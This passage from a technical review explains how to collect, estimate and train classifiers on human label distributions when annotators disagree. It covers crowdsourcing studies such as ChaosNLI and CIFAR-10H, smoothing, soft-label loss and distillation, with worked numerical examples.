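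Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to word meanings, with up to 25 crowdsourced labels per sentence. It gave one meaning a very high probability in most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had low agreement. This is useful if each sentence has one correct meaning, but it doesn't show that each does, since the model would give one label for the comment an equally high probability.

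If a group of readers consistently takes sarcasm as rudeness, this model also treats them as poor annotators and gives their votes less weight on other items. Xu and Jurgens describe a successor, NUTMEG, that estimates labels separately for each demographic group. This should help when the disagreement is between groups, though readers within a group can disagree too.

### Partial-label learning

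The term "ambiguous label" can confuse anyone searching the literature, because in partial-label learning it means a set of candidate labels, exactly one of which is correct. For example, if a news photograph shows three people and its caption gives three names, each face has three candidate names, and the learner must work out which one is right.

A common loss for this problem is −log Σₖ qₖ, summed over the candidates. If the candidates are "civil" and "rude", the forecast (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) has a loss of −log 0.95 = 0.051. So does (0.15, 0.8, 0.05), because the loss ignores how the forecast divides probability among the candidates. A label distribution consists of exactly that division, so these methods don't solve the problem of ambiguous comments. (Many conformal methods for noisy labels also assume one clean label behind the annotations.)

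### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the idea that each example has a single true label when the task involves interpretation. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. In one sentence, antibiotics were the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". In another, with antibiotics in short supply, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus, and the workers split between "treats" and "prevents". Aroyo and Welty take this split as a measure of how unclearly the sentence expresses either relation.

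They also argue that detailed guidelines can hide ambiguity. One set of guidelines required annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" is labeled as placing her in the capital. Such a rule makes annotators agree without making the label more accurate.

Whether a lesion is melanoma doesn't depend on how dermatologists vote, so Aroyo and Welty go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Their case is much stronger for sentences, where the classifier often has to predict what a competent reader understands.

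The best evidence that disagreement is signal comes from *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019). They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing raters who were unreliable or had too few usable ratings left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They then rescaled the ratings because people use sliders differently.

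They reasoned that if disagreement is just noise around one true answer, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve, possibly wider for hard pairs but still with one peak. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. They then compared how well the models predicted the ten held-out ratings, so a second peak would improve the prediction only if it also appeared among the held-out raters.

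For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight, and extra peaks generally improved the predictions. The label for one such pair depended on whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Most pairs had a single peak, so the study also supports the usual assumption of consensus for much of the data.

A second peak that reappears with new raters is strong evidence against random clicking. It is weaker evidence that both answers are reasonable, because a misunderstanding shared by many raters could also produce a second peak.

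Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that disagreement can come from ambiguity or from error. She calls plausible differences "human label variation", partly because "disagreement" suggests that the answers can't all be right, and she counts attention slips as errors. She wants datasets to keep every annotator's label, and lists separating errors from signal as an open challenge. In a literature review, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call the belief in a single ground truth a "positivistic fallacy" that treats disagreement as technical noise.

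### Annotators who reject their own labels

Some disagreement is noise, so raw counts can make ambiguity look far more common than it is. Uma and colleagues describe a game in which players decide what expressions in a text refer to, with about 20 judgements per expression. Players gave more than one interpretation for 64.3% of the expressions, but only about 10% were genuinely ambiguous. A low error rate could explain the gap. If each of 20 players independently makes a mistake 5% of the time, 64% of expressions will receive at least one wrong answer.

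Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate ambiguity from error by asking annotators to judge their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. They could choose several labels for a pair. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, which were anonymous, and decided whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if every annotator who had given it rejected their own explanation for it.

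The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. The pairs had an average of 1.76 different labels each before this check and 1.50 after the errors were removed. About one label in seven was therefore an error, but many of these pairs, which were chosen because their labels were contested, still had more than one valid label.

The results are also evidence against deleting labels just because they are rare. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by their number of votes from the 100 ChaosNLI annotators, and only 35 of the 100 labels with the fewest votes were errors. That is well above the overall error rate of 15%, but deleting all 100 would have removed 65 labels that at least one annotator still considered valid. Ranking by the other annotators' judgements of the explanations did better, with 47 errors in the top 100.

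Taking back a label doesn't prove that it was wrong. In one example, the context was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement was that they can cost as much as $5. The annotator who had chosen contradiction later rejected that label, while two other annotators accepted it. Annotators may change their minds because someone else's explanation is persuasive, or stand by a mistake because they still misunderstand the task.

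Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to test whether the annotators shared one standard. They modelled the chance that a judge would accept an explanation, with separate effects for the sentence pair, the judge, the author of the explanation and the combination of author and judge. If the annotators shared one standard, most of the variation should come from some sentence pairs being harder than others. But judges varied slightly more than sentence pairs, with standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97 on the log-odds scale, and combinations of author and judge had a standard deviation of 0.48.

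Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit several individual truths better than one shared truth. This seems only moderately convincing, because there were only four annotators and the 16 combinations included people judging their own explanations. Some of the combination effect may therefore come from annotators preferring their own answers. The researchers call the method evidence rather than proof, since annotators can also agree because they share a bad shortcut.

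### Tests for a new dataset

Few projects have the budget for two rounds of explanations, but one cheaper check is to have the same people label some items again after a delay. With labels split 60/30/10, two randomly chosen readers give the comment the same label with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If every reader has a settled view, each will repeat their own label nearly every time, and the disagreement is between people. If readers match their own earlier labels only 46% of the time, they are no more consistent with themselves than with each other. They may be careless, or each may find the comment hard to classify, and asking for their reasons can help to tell which.

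Annotators often give a different answer when they label the same item again. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Without a repeat round, a project could easily mistake this inconsistency for a difference in perspective between annotators.

Discussion among annotators is good at exposing slips and misread instructions, since people usually concede these at once. It is less reliable when annotators agree only after a long argument, because some may have deferred to a senior or more stubborn colleague. Recording labels privately before and after the discussion shows who changed their label, and their reasons show whether they noticed a mistake or just deferred. Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept annotators' explanations anonymous to limit group pressure.

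Giving annotators more information tests whether they disagreed because they filled in missing details differently, but it can also increase disagreement. In a further experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people pairs of single words, the same words in sentences, or the sentences with a full paragraph of context. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain some of the increase, but they also give readers more to interpret.

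Adding annotators shows whether a split was an accident of a small sample. In ChaosNLI, collecting 100 new labels per pair produced near-consensus on the pair about the woman with headphones, but the parachute pair stayed evenly divided. A split can also persist because annotators err at a steady rate, so persistence alone doesn't establish ambiguity.

If a fraction c of readers click at random among three labels, each wrong label gets about c/3 of the votes. For this to explain the comment's 10% for "threatening", 30% of readers would have to click at random, and "rude" would then also get only 10%, not 30%. Votes on items with obvious answers show whether c is close to that high.

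Extra context settles the label for a classifier only if that context is part of its input. A classifier that receives only the comment can't distinguish a joke between friends from an insult in the same words, so it should still spread probability over the labels, even if every annotator who read the whole conversation was certain.

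## Collecting annotations and building a label distribution

A label distribution describes how a particular group of people answers a particular question. Suppose half the annotators are moderators, whose distribution for the comment is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), and half are ordinary users, whose distribution is (0.4, 0.45, 0.15). The combined distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). With three moderators for every user, it would be (0.7, 0.225, 0.075), and with users alone, "rude" would be the most likely label. The people running a project therefore have to decide whose reactions the classifier should predict before they recruit annotators, because adding more annotators from the wrong group reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the bias.

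The wording of the task also affects the label distribution. For CIFAR-10H, each annotator clicked one class per image, and on average about 5% of an image's votes went to classes other than the most popular one. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) describes another half a million judgements of the same images, collected for labels that cover all ten classes, and there the average share outside the top class was about 20%. Because the images were the same, the fourfold difference must come from the question and the annotators. The size of this spread matters for evaluation, since *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) treats such spread as a limit on what can be learned from any accuracy score.

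Annotators also differ in how they fill in the form. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants, all women in their mid-20s and native English speakers, mark the emotions in 1,677 sentences of *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two marked emotions in most sentences, while the third did so in only 184 and left nearly all the others blank. If a blank means "no emotion", her agreement with each of the others is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 184 sentences she labeled, it is between 0.38 and 0.39, not far below the 0.49 between the other two.

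The form had a separate option for "no emotion", so Ohman and Koufakou treated blanks as missing answers and divided each emotion's votes by the number of people who had labelled the sentence. If two annotators choose "sadness" and the third leaves a blank, the vote fraction for sadness is 2/2 rather than 2/3. Without the "no emotion" option, a blank could have meant either no emotion or a missing answer, and nobody could have told which fraction was right.

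### Sampling error

Even with the right people and a good form, a handful of votes gives a noisy estimate. If m annotators answer independently and each chooses a label with probability π, the vote fraction has a standard error of

√(π(1 − π) / m)

The standard error is the typical distance between the vote fraction and π. Halving it takes four times as many annotators.

| Annotators | Standard error for π = 0.7 | Standard error for π = 0.1 | Chance that a label with π = 0.1 gets no votes |
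|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.042 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.030 | under 0.01% |

With five annotators, a label that 70% of people would choose can easily get two votes or five. The problem is worse for rare labels. If few readers find a comment threatening, most panels of five would include none of them, and that label would get a probability of zero in the dataset.

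The formula also assumes a new random sample of annotators for each input. If the same three people label the whole dataset, their habits shift the labels in the same direction on every input, and adding inputs doesn't average out the effect.

### Dirichlet smoothing

A zero is a problem when the estimate is later compared with a forecast by log loss or KL divergence, both of which can become infinite. Dirichlet smoothing avoids zeros by adding a small number α of imaginary votes to each of the K labels:

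estimate for label k = (votes for k + α) / (m + Kα)

The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over label distributions. The estimate is the mean of the posterior distribution you get by starting with a Dirichlet prior that favours no label and updating it on the votes.

For the comment's votes of 6, 3 and 1, α = 1/3 adds one imaginary vote in total and gives (0.576, 0.303, 0.121). With α = 1, the estimate is noticeably flatter, at (0.538, 0.308, 0.154). The effect is larger with fewer votes. If three readers split 2, 1 and 0, the vote fractions are (0.667, 0.333, 0), and α = 1/3 changes them to (0.583, 0.333, 0.083), which happens to be close to the true distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

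Smoothing pulls every input's label distribution towards an even split, even when all the readers agree. If ten readers all choose "civil", α = 1 gives that label a probability of only 0.846.

### Why few votes understate ambiguity

Vote fractions are unbiased, but their entropy is lower on average than the true entropy. A single vote always gives an entropy of zero, however contested the input is. With three votes on the comment, there is a 24.4% chance that all three agree (entropy 0), a 64.8% chance of a 2–1 split (0.637) and a 10.8% chance of three different answers (1.099). The average entropy is therefore 0.53, while the true entropy is 0.898. The average rises to 0.78 with ten votes and 0.89 with a hundred.

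The entropy of the observed labels is, on average, lower than the true entropy because entropy is a concave function. Chance pushes some samples towards an even split and others towards agreement, and the samples that lean towards agreement lower the estimate more than the others raise it. For large m, the average shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2m). A dataset with five annotators per input will look less ambiguous than one with fifty, even if people disagree equally about both.

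Smoothing raises the entropy again, but it doesn't help distinguish contested inputs from clear ones. With ten unanimous votes for "civil", the entropy is 0.27 at α = 1/3 and 0.54 at α = 1.

### How many annotators are enough

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how the number of annotators per training example affects a classifier's predictions. The experiment used the 3,113 ChaosNLI sentence pairs that have 100 votes each. Kohli sampled 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 votes for each training pair and trained a language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, to predict the fraction of votes for each label. A baseline model was trained on only the majority label. Kohli then compared the models' predictions for 467 held-out pairs with the full 100-vote distributions, and repeated the experiment with five random starts of the model and five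 random draws of annotators for each start.

The comparison used KL divergence and entropy correlation. Entropy correlation is the correlation, across inputs, between the entropy of the forecast and the entropy of the votes. It is high when the model's forecasts are more spread out for the pairs that people disagree about more.

| Votes per training pair | KL divergence | Share of the gain | Entropy correlation | Share of the gain |
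|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

(The "gain" is the improvement from the majority label to all 100 votes.)

About ten annotators were enough for KL divergence, but entropy correlation kept improving until somewhere between 20 and 50 annotators. Even with three votes, keeping them as fractions did far better on both measures than using the majority label.

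Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate reasonably well. Entropy also depends on the rarer labels. The same pattern appears in the training targets, where the entropy of three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with twenty.

The difference between the two measures also appeared with a second language model and on DICES-990, a set of 990 conversations, each with at least 58 safety ratings. On that dataset, three votes captured 90% of the gain in KL divergence and 62% of the gain in entropy correlation. The exact thresholds are less certain, partly because ChaosNLI consists of pairs chosen for disagreement. Kohli also used all 100 votes on a separate set of validation pairs to decide when to stop training, so a project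 with only ten votes per input, including for validation, might do somewhat worse.

Smoothing partly made up for having fewer votes. In runs with a single random start, smoothing ten votes with α = 1/3 lowered the KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 the model reached with all 100 votes. Entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the result was still below the 0.640 for 100 votes. Heavier smoothing did harm when there were few votes. With three votes, α = 1 raised the KL divergence from 0.160 to 0.209.

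Kohli replaced the vote fractions with the output of a Dawid–Skene model on DICES-350, a related dataset with at least 104 ratings per item, and the results were much worse. With ten votes per item, the KL divergence from the full vote fractions was 0.32 for the raw votes and 4.29 for Dawid–Skene. The Dawid–Skene model put more than 99% of the probability on one label for 98% of the items, which is a failure only if the goal is to describe the disagreement.

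### Asking each annotator for probabilities

A vote doesn't record how unsure the annotator was. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, imagine an image for which every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. All the votes go to the same class, so the image looks unambiguous.

They therefore asked 248 people for class probabilities on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, most of which had high-entropy labels in CIFAR-10H. Each participant named the most probable class and its probability, could do the same for a second class, and ticked any classes the image definitely did not show. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, for example, the researchers split the remaining 10% equally among the classes the participant had not ruled out. They then averaged the answers of about six people per image to produce a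 dataset called CIFAR-10S.

To test the labels, they trained image classifiers on 900 of these images plus 6,100 others with one-hot labels. On held-out CIFAR-10H images, the cross-entropy was 2.03 when the 900 images also had one-hot labels, 1.33 when they had vote fractions from 51 annotators, and 1.37 when they had averaged probabilities from six. The last two results are within each other's margin of error, so probabilities from six annotators worked about as well as single votes from 51.

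However, detailed answers from six people took more total time per image than clicks from 51, at 192 seconds compared with 92. These totals use the median times of 32 seconds for a detailed answer and 1.8 seconds for a click. Collecting detailed answers makes sense when few qualified people exist, as in some medical specialties, but not when the project pays by the hour and can recruit freely.

A simpler form, in which annotators name the two most probable classes without giving probabilities, might keep most of the benefit. Collins and colleagues simulated this by splitting the probability equally between the two classes. When training drew one annotator's answer at a time, the cross-entropy was 1.30 for the simpler form and 1.28 for the full one, again within the margin of error. They estimate that the simpler form would take 77 seconds per image for six people, assuming that every entry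 takes equally long. They still conclude that the probabilities help, because the full form did slightly better on most of their measures, but the evidence for that seems weak.

Averaged probabilities also estimate a different quantity from π(x). In the 51–49 example, the next annotator would almost certainly vote for the favoured class, so its probability in the label distribution is close to 1, while the averaged answer is 0.51. Collins and colleagues narrowed this gap by asking participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond. Even so, the label entropies in CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10H had a correlation of only about 0.6 across images. Sampling noise explains some of the mismatch, but mixing the two kinds of label in one dataset would be risky.

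### Yes, no or unsure

People are also poor at putting numbers on their own confidence. Collins and colleagues reply that careful elicitation can still produce reliable numbers, and that forcing an unsure annotator to choose one label loses even more information. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, did not ask for numerical confidence. They showed 480 people images of handwritten digits, with about six people per image, and asked them to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. They preferred this to a checklist because survey research has found that people tend to tick the first plausible option and think less about the rest.

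To build a distribution, they count "yes" as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, divide each annotator's scores by their sum, and average over annotators. Someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes 0.667 to 4 and 0.333 to 9. An alternative version also counts "unsure" as 1, so the same answers contribute 0.5 to each. The answers don't determine which weight is right, but the choice affects how ambiguous the image appears.

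Pavlovic and colleagues used the same form to collect labels for artificial digits, which a neural network had made by blending two digits. These images already had label distributions from a classifier. The most common human answer differed from the classifier's top label on about a third of them, while the label changed for about 3% of ordinary handwritten digits. Blending two digits produces ambiguous images, but the blend is a poor predictor of how people label them.

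### Turning rankings into a distribution

Doctors often give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that might explain what they see. The lists differ in length and can contain ties. Inverse rank normalisation, which Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, use to build prediction sets for skin conditions, turns such lists into a distribution. A condition in first place gets a weight of 1, one in second place gets 1/2, one in third place gets 1/3, and tied conditions share the weight of their place. In symbols, if Bᵢ is the group of conditions that a doctor puts in place i, and |Bᵢ| is its size, then

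weight of condition y = Σ 1 / (i · |Bᵢ|), summing over the doctors who listed y, with i the place each gave it

Dividing by the sum of all the weights gives the distribution.

Suppose doctor A ranks naevus (an ordinary mole) first and melanoma second. Doctor B ranks melanoma first, with naevus and keratosis (a harmless growth) tied for second.

| Condition | Doctor A | Doctor B | Total weight | Probability |
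|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.417 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.500 |
| Keratosis | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

If only first choices counted, naevus and melanoma would each get 0.5 and keratosis would get 0. Using the full ranking adds information, but the resulting distribution no longer estimates how often a doctor would choose each label.

The weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 are a convention, and they give more influence to hesitant doctors, who list more conditions. A doctor who lists one condition contributes a total weight of 1, while one who ranks three contributes 1.83. If one doctor names only melanoma and another ranks naevus, keratosis and melanoma in that order, melanoma gets a probability of 0.47. Scaling each doctor's weights to add up to 1 before combining them would give it 0.59.

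The Plackett–Luce model is a less arbitrary alternative. It assumes that a doctor picks the first condition at random from the label distribution, then picks the second from the conditions that remain, in proportion to their probabilities, and so on. If melanoma, naevus and keratosis have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the chance of the ranking "naevus, melanoma, keratosis" is 0.4 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.33. We can then look for the distributions that make the observed rankings likely.

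### Treating the distribution itself as uncertain

Ten votes or six rankings could have come from many different label distributions. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) therefore score a classifier against many candidate distributions instead of one.

Adding one imaginary vote per label to the comment's real votes gives a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 7, 4 and 2, whose average is the smoothed estimate (0.538, 0.308, 0.154). If we draw a thousand label distributions from it, "civil" is the most probable label in about 81% of them, "rude" in 17% and "threatening" in 2%. Stutz and colleagues call the 81% the annotation certainty. A classifier that predicts "civil" therefore scores 0.81 on this comment instead of 1, and one that predicts "rude" scores 0.17 instead of 0. The average of a classifier's scores over all inputs is its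 uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

They applied the method to a dataset of skin photographs with 419 possible conditions, where several dermatologists had given a differential diagnosis for each case. They drew candidate distributions from a Plackett–Luce model and from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the result of inverse rank normalisation. Both have a parameter for how much to trust the annotators, and with unlimited trust each reduces to a single fixed distribution. The data don't determine the right amount of trust, so the researchers report results for a range of values.

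In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between melanoma and haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One classifier's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma. They contained the most probable condition in 70% of draws from the Plackett–Luce model and 52% of draws from the Dirichlet version. A second classifier suggested both conditions, and its figures were 100% and 99%. An evaluation against haemangioma alone would have counted both classifiers as correct, although the first had left out a possible cancer.

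At least a quarter of the cases had an annotation certainty well below 1. Earlier evaluations had used only the top condition from inverse rank normalisation, which typically overstated how often a classifier's three suggestions included the right condition. With a medium level of trust, the accuracy of a single classifier could differ by up to four percentage points between the best and worst draws, which is enough to change which of two similar models looks better.

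Annotation certainty, however, measures how certain the top label is, not how much annotators disagree. If a hundred readers split 60–30–10 on the comment, "civil" is the top label in about 99.9% of draws. The adjusted accuracy of a classifier that predicts "civil" then returns almost to 1, even though four in ten readers chose another label. Stutz and colleagues point out this limitation. They also tried a stricter score that requires the classifier's top two or three conditions to match those of the drawn distribution exactly. Accuracy fell sharply, and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

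The stricter score may be more relevant for skin photographs. Two dermatologists reviewed the cases with the lowest certainty and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes, so more annotators would not have resolved it.

A low score on ambiguous cases is weak evidence of poor skill. If annotators split evenly among three labels, an expert will match a randomly chosen colleague one time in three, which is no better than guessing. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* concludes more generally that experts can hardly ever get high accuracy scores unless the annotators were nearly certain, and that on uncertain inputs an expert and a random labeller may be indistinguishable.

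How much this matters varies between datasets. Stutz and colleagues found that only 178 of the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10H had a certainty below 99%. About half of the Wikipedia comments that most annotators had called toxic had a low certainty.

### Many labels on few inputs, or few labels on many

With a budget of 10,000 labels, a project can label 10,000 comments once or 1,000 comments ten times. Kohli's experiment kept the set of inputs fixed, so it can't show which is better for training, and Kohli describes the best split as an open question. In principle, one sampled label per input is a sufficient training target, which favours labelling more comments once each.

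The case for labeling more comments, rather than collecting more labels per comment, is clearest when the goal is to estimate an overall frequency. Suppose half the comments on a platform seem civil to every reader and the rest seem civil to one reader in five, so the overall share of "civil" labels is 0.6. With 10,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated share is 0.005 if each label is for a different comment, but 0.013 if 1,000 comments get ten labels each. The second error is larger because labels for the same comment partly repeat the same information.

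Single labels can't show where the disagreement is, though. A platform where every comment has a 0.6 chance of being called civil would also produce 60% "civil" labels. Two labels per comment are enough to distinguish the platforms, because two readers would agree on 84% of comments on the first and 52% on the second. Identifying the contested comments takes many more labels per comment, as the standard errors and Kohli's results for entropy show.

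A sensible compromise is to collect a few labels for each training input and many for each input in a smaller evaluation set. CIFAR-10 ended up with roughly this arrangement, although the judgements in CIFAR-10H would have been enough to give every training image ten labels instead.

Collecting three votes and asking for more only when they disagree saves money but misses some ambiguous inputs. Three readers have a 24% chance of agreeing on the comment with the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so about a quarter of equally ambiguous comments would enter the dataset as unanimous. A project that collects votes this way should also buy extra votes for a random sample of the inputs on which the first three agreed, to estimate how many of them are contested.

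## Training a classifier on label distributions

An ordinary classifier can be trained on label distributions. It still outputs one probability per class, and only the target in the loss changes, from a one-hot label to a soft one.

### The loss and its gradient

For a target t and a forecast q, the soft-label cross-entropy is

L = −Σₖ tₖ log qₖ

Its minimum is at q = t, as shown earlier. To see how training moves the forecast towards t, write the loss in terms of the logits. Since log qₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and the targets sum to 1,

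L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σₖ tₖ zₖ

The derivative of the first term with respect to zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just qₖ. The derivative of the sum is tₖ, so

∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − tₖ

The gradient is the prediction minus the target. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the logits of labels whose forecast is too low and lowers those whose forecast is too high. (In a real network, training adjusts the weights that produce the logits, using the same differences.)

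The forecast for the comment is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). The last column of the table shows the forecast after subtracting the gradient from the logits once.

| Target | Loss | Gradient | Forecast after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot: (1, 0, 0) | 0.223 | (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.847, 0.112, 0.041) |
| Soft: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.003 | (0.2, −0.15, −0.05) | (0.743, 0.198, 0.060) |

The two gradients are exact opposites because this forecast happens to be halfway between the two targets. Training on the one-hot label makes an overconfident classifier more confident, while training on the soft label reduces its overconfidence.

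The soft target has the larger loss, but 0.898 of the 1.003 is the entropy of the readers' answers, which no classifier can remove. Loss curves for the two kinds of training are therefore comparable only after subtracting that entropy from the soft-target loss. With the soft target, the gradient reaches zero at finite logits, for example 1.79, 1.10 and 0. It never reaches zero with the one-hot target because the softmax can't output exactly 1, so training can keep widening the gap between the logits.

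*Distributions In, Distributions Out* defends this loss partly by mistakenly claiming that the KL divergence with its arguments swapped would be lowest at (1, 0, 0). The swapped divergence is also zero when the forecast equals the label distribution, and it is 0.51 at (1, 0, 0). Better reasons to avoid the swapped divergence are that it is infinite whenever a label received no votes and that it can't be averaged over single annotations.

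### Repeating the input once per annotation

A project can also skip the label distribution and put the comment into the training set ten times, with six copies labelled "civil", three "rude" and one "threatening". The losses for the three labels are −log 0.8 = 0.223, −log 0.15 = 1.897 and −log 0.05 = 2.996. Their average over the ten copies is

0.6 × 0.223 + 0.3 × 1.897 + 0.1 × 2.996 = 1.003

This equals the soft-label loss, as it would for any forecast, because both calculations use the vote fractions as weights. The average gradient is also the same.

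In practice the two methods can behave differently. With one copy per annotation, a comment with ten annotations counts ten times as much as a comment with one, unless one reweights the copies, whereas soft labels give every comment equal weight. Copying also makes the individual steps noisier. The gradient for the "civil" logit is −0.2 on six of the copies and 0.8 on the other four, and these average to 0.2. Copying also enlarges the training set, by a factor of 100 on ChaosNLI.

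*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 training methods, including soft-label training and training on repeated annotations. These two performed about equally well in most cases. With LLaMA 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, repeated annotations did better on ChaosNLI and on a small hate-speech dataset, even when soft-label training ran for as many steps. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that large models benefit from training on one label at a time because it leaves them more freedom in how they fit the distribution. But they tuned the learning rate and batch size only for the smaller models and ran LLaMA on default settings, which may have suited repeated annotations better.

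### Label smoothing

Label smoothing softens a one-hot label without any extra annotations. It moves a fixed share α of the probability from the stored label to an even split over all K classes:

tₖ = (1 − α) · [k is the stored label] + α/K

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.3, the comment's target becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A comment that all ten readers called civil gets the same target, so smoothing can't teach the classifier which of the two is ambiguous. Raising α to 0.6 gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). That happens to be right about "civil" for the contested comment, but it is badly wrong for the unanimous one, and it still treats "rude" and "threatening" as equally likely.

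A smoothed classifier could still come reasonably close to the label distributions on average, which would leave little reason to pay for annotations. Kohli tested this on ChaosNLI with five values of α from 0.05 to 0.5. The table divides the test pairs into thirds by the entropy of their 100 votes and gives the KL divergence for each third.

| Training target | Clearest third | Middle third | Most contested third | Entropy correlation |
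|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.446 |
| Fractions of 100 votes | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 0.643 |

Smoothing reduced the overall KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175 at the best setting, compared with 0.136 for soft labels. Heavy smoothing beat soft labels on the most contested pairs, where the votes are already close to an even split, but it more than doubled the error on the clearest pairs. No value of α meaningfully improved the entropy correlation over majority labels.

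The soft-label model may have had an advantage because it learned from the same 100 people who supplied the test distributions. To check this, Kohli retrained the models on the votes of 80 annotators and tested them against the votes of the other 20. The entropy correlation was 0.577 for soft labels and at most 0.417 for smoothing.

The advantage isn't universal. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) measures the gap between manuscript classifiers' predictions and an expert's distribution over script types, using a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. For regional style, the gap was 0.290 with one-hot training, 0.216 with smoothing and 0.193 with soft labels, so smoothing captured about three quarters of the gain. Smoothing and soft labels differed more on transitional manuscripts, where the gaps were 0.264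 and 0.196. The paper found no evidence that soft labels helped with a second property of the script, its mode. Even for regional style, the gain over one-hot training was statistically significant in only one of two repeated runs.

### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a trained network (the teacher) supplies the soft labels, and a second network (the student) trains on them. The teacher can spread probability across the classes more for some inputs than for others, which label smoothing does not do. Its soft labels can also be less noisy than those based on a few annotators' votes, because its prediction for one comment draws on what it learned from similar comments.

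But the student also learns the teacher's errors about how ambiguous an example is. If a teacher has learned perfectly from majority votes of three readers, its target for the comment is (0.684, 0.252, 0.064), and a student that matches this target exactly will be just as overconfident. Peterson and colleagues note more generally that a network is not guaranteed to have learned the right similarities between classes.

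The digit study by Pavlovic and colleagues shows that a teacher's labels can differ greatly from human judgments. They trained small networks on the artificial digits that blend two others, using label distributions from either an existing classifier or the new human labels. On contested images, LeNet (a small image network) trained on the classifier's labels matched those labels 88% of the time but the most common human answer only 56% of the time. When trained on the human distributions, it matched the most common human answer 65% of the time. Its KL divergence from the human distributions was then 0.48, compared with 1.61 when trained on the classifier's labels.

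This evidence comes from only one teacher and one unusual kind of image, and Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether better methods would come closer to human judgements. A high score against the teacher's labels isn't evidence that a method comes closer to those judgements.

### One output per annotator

Another approach uses a network with one shared body and a separate output, or head, for each annotator. Each head trains only on that annotator's labels, and the average of the heads' predictions estimates the label distribution.

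The heads' outputs can be averaged as probabilities or as votes. If three heads give "rude" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, the mean is 0.6. If each head's most likely answer counts as one vote, two of the three votes are for "rude", which gives 0.67. Averaging votes treats each annotator as perfectly consistent, while averaging probabilities allows for people who might answer differently on another day.

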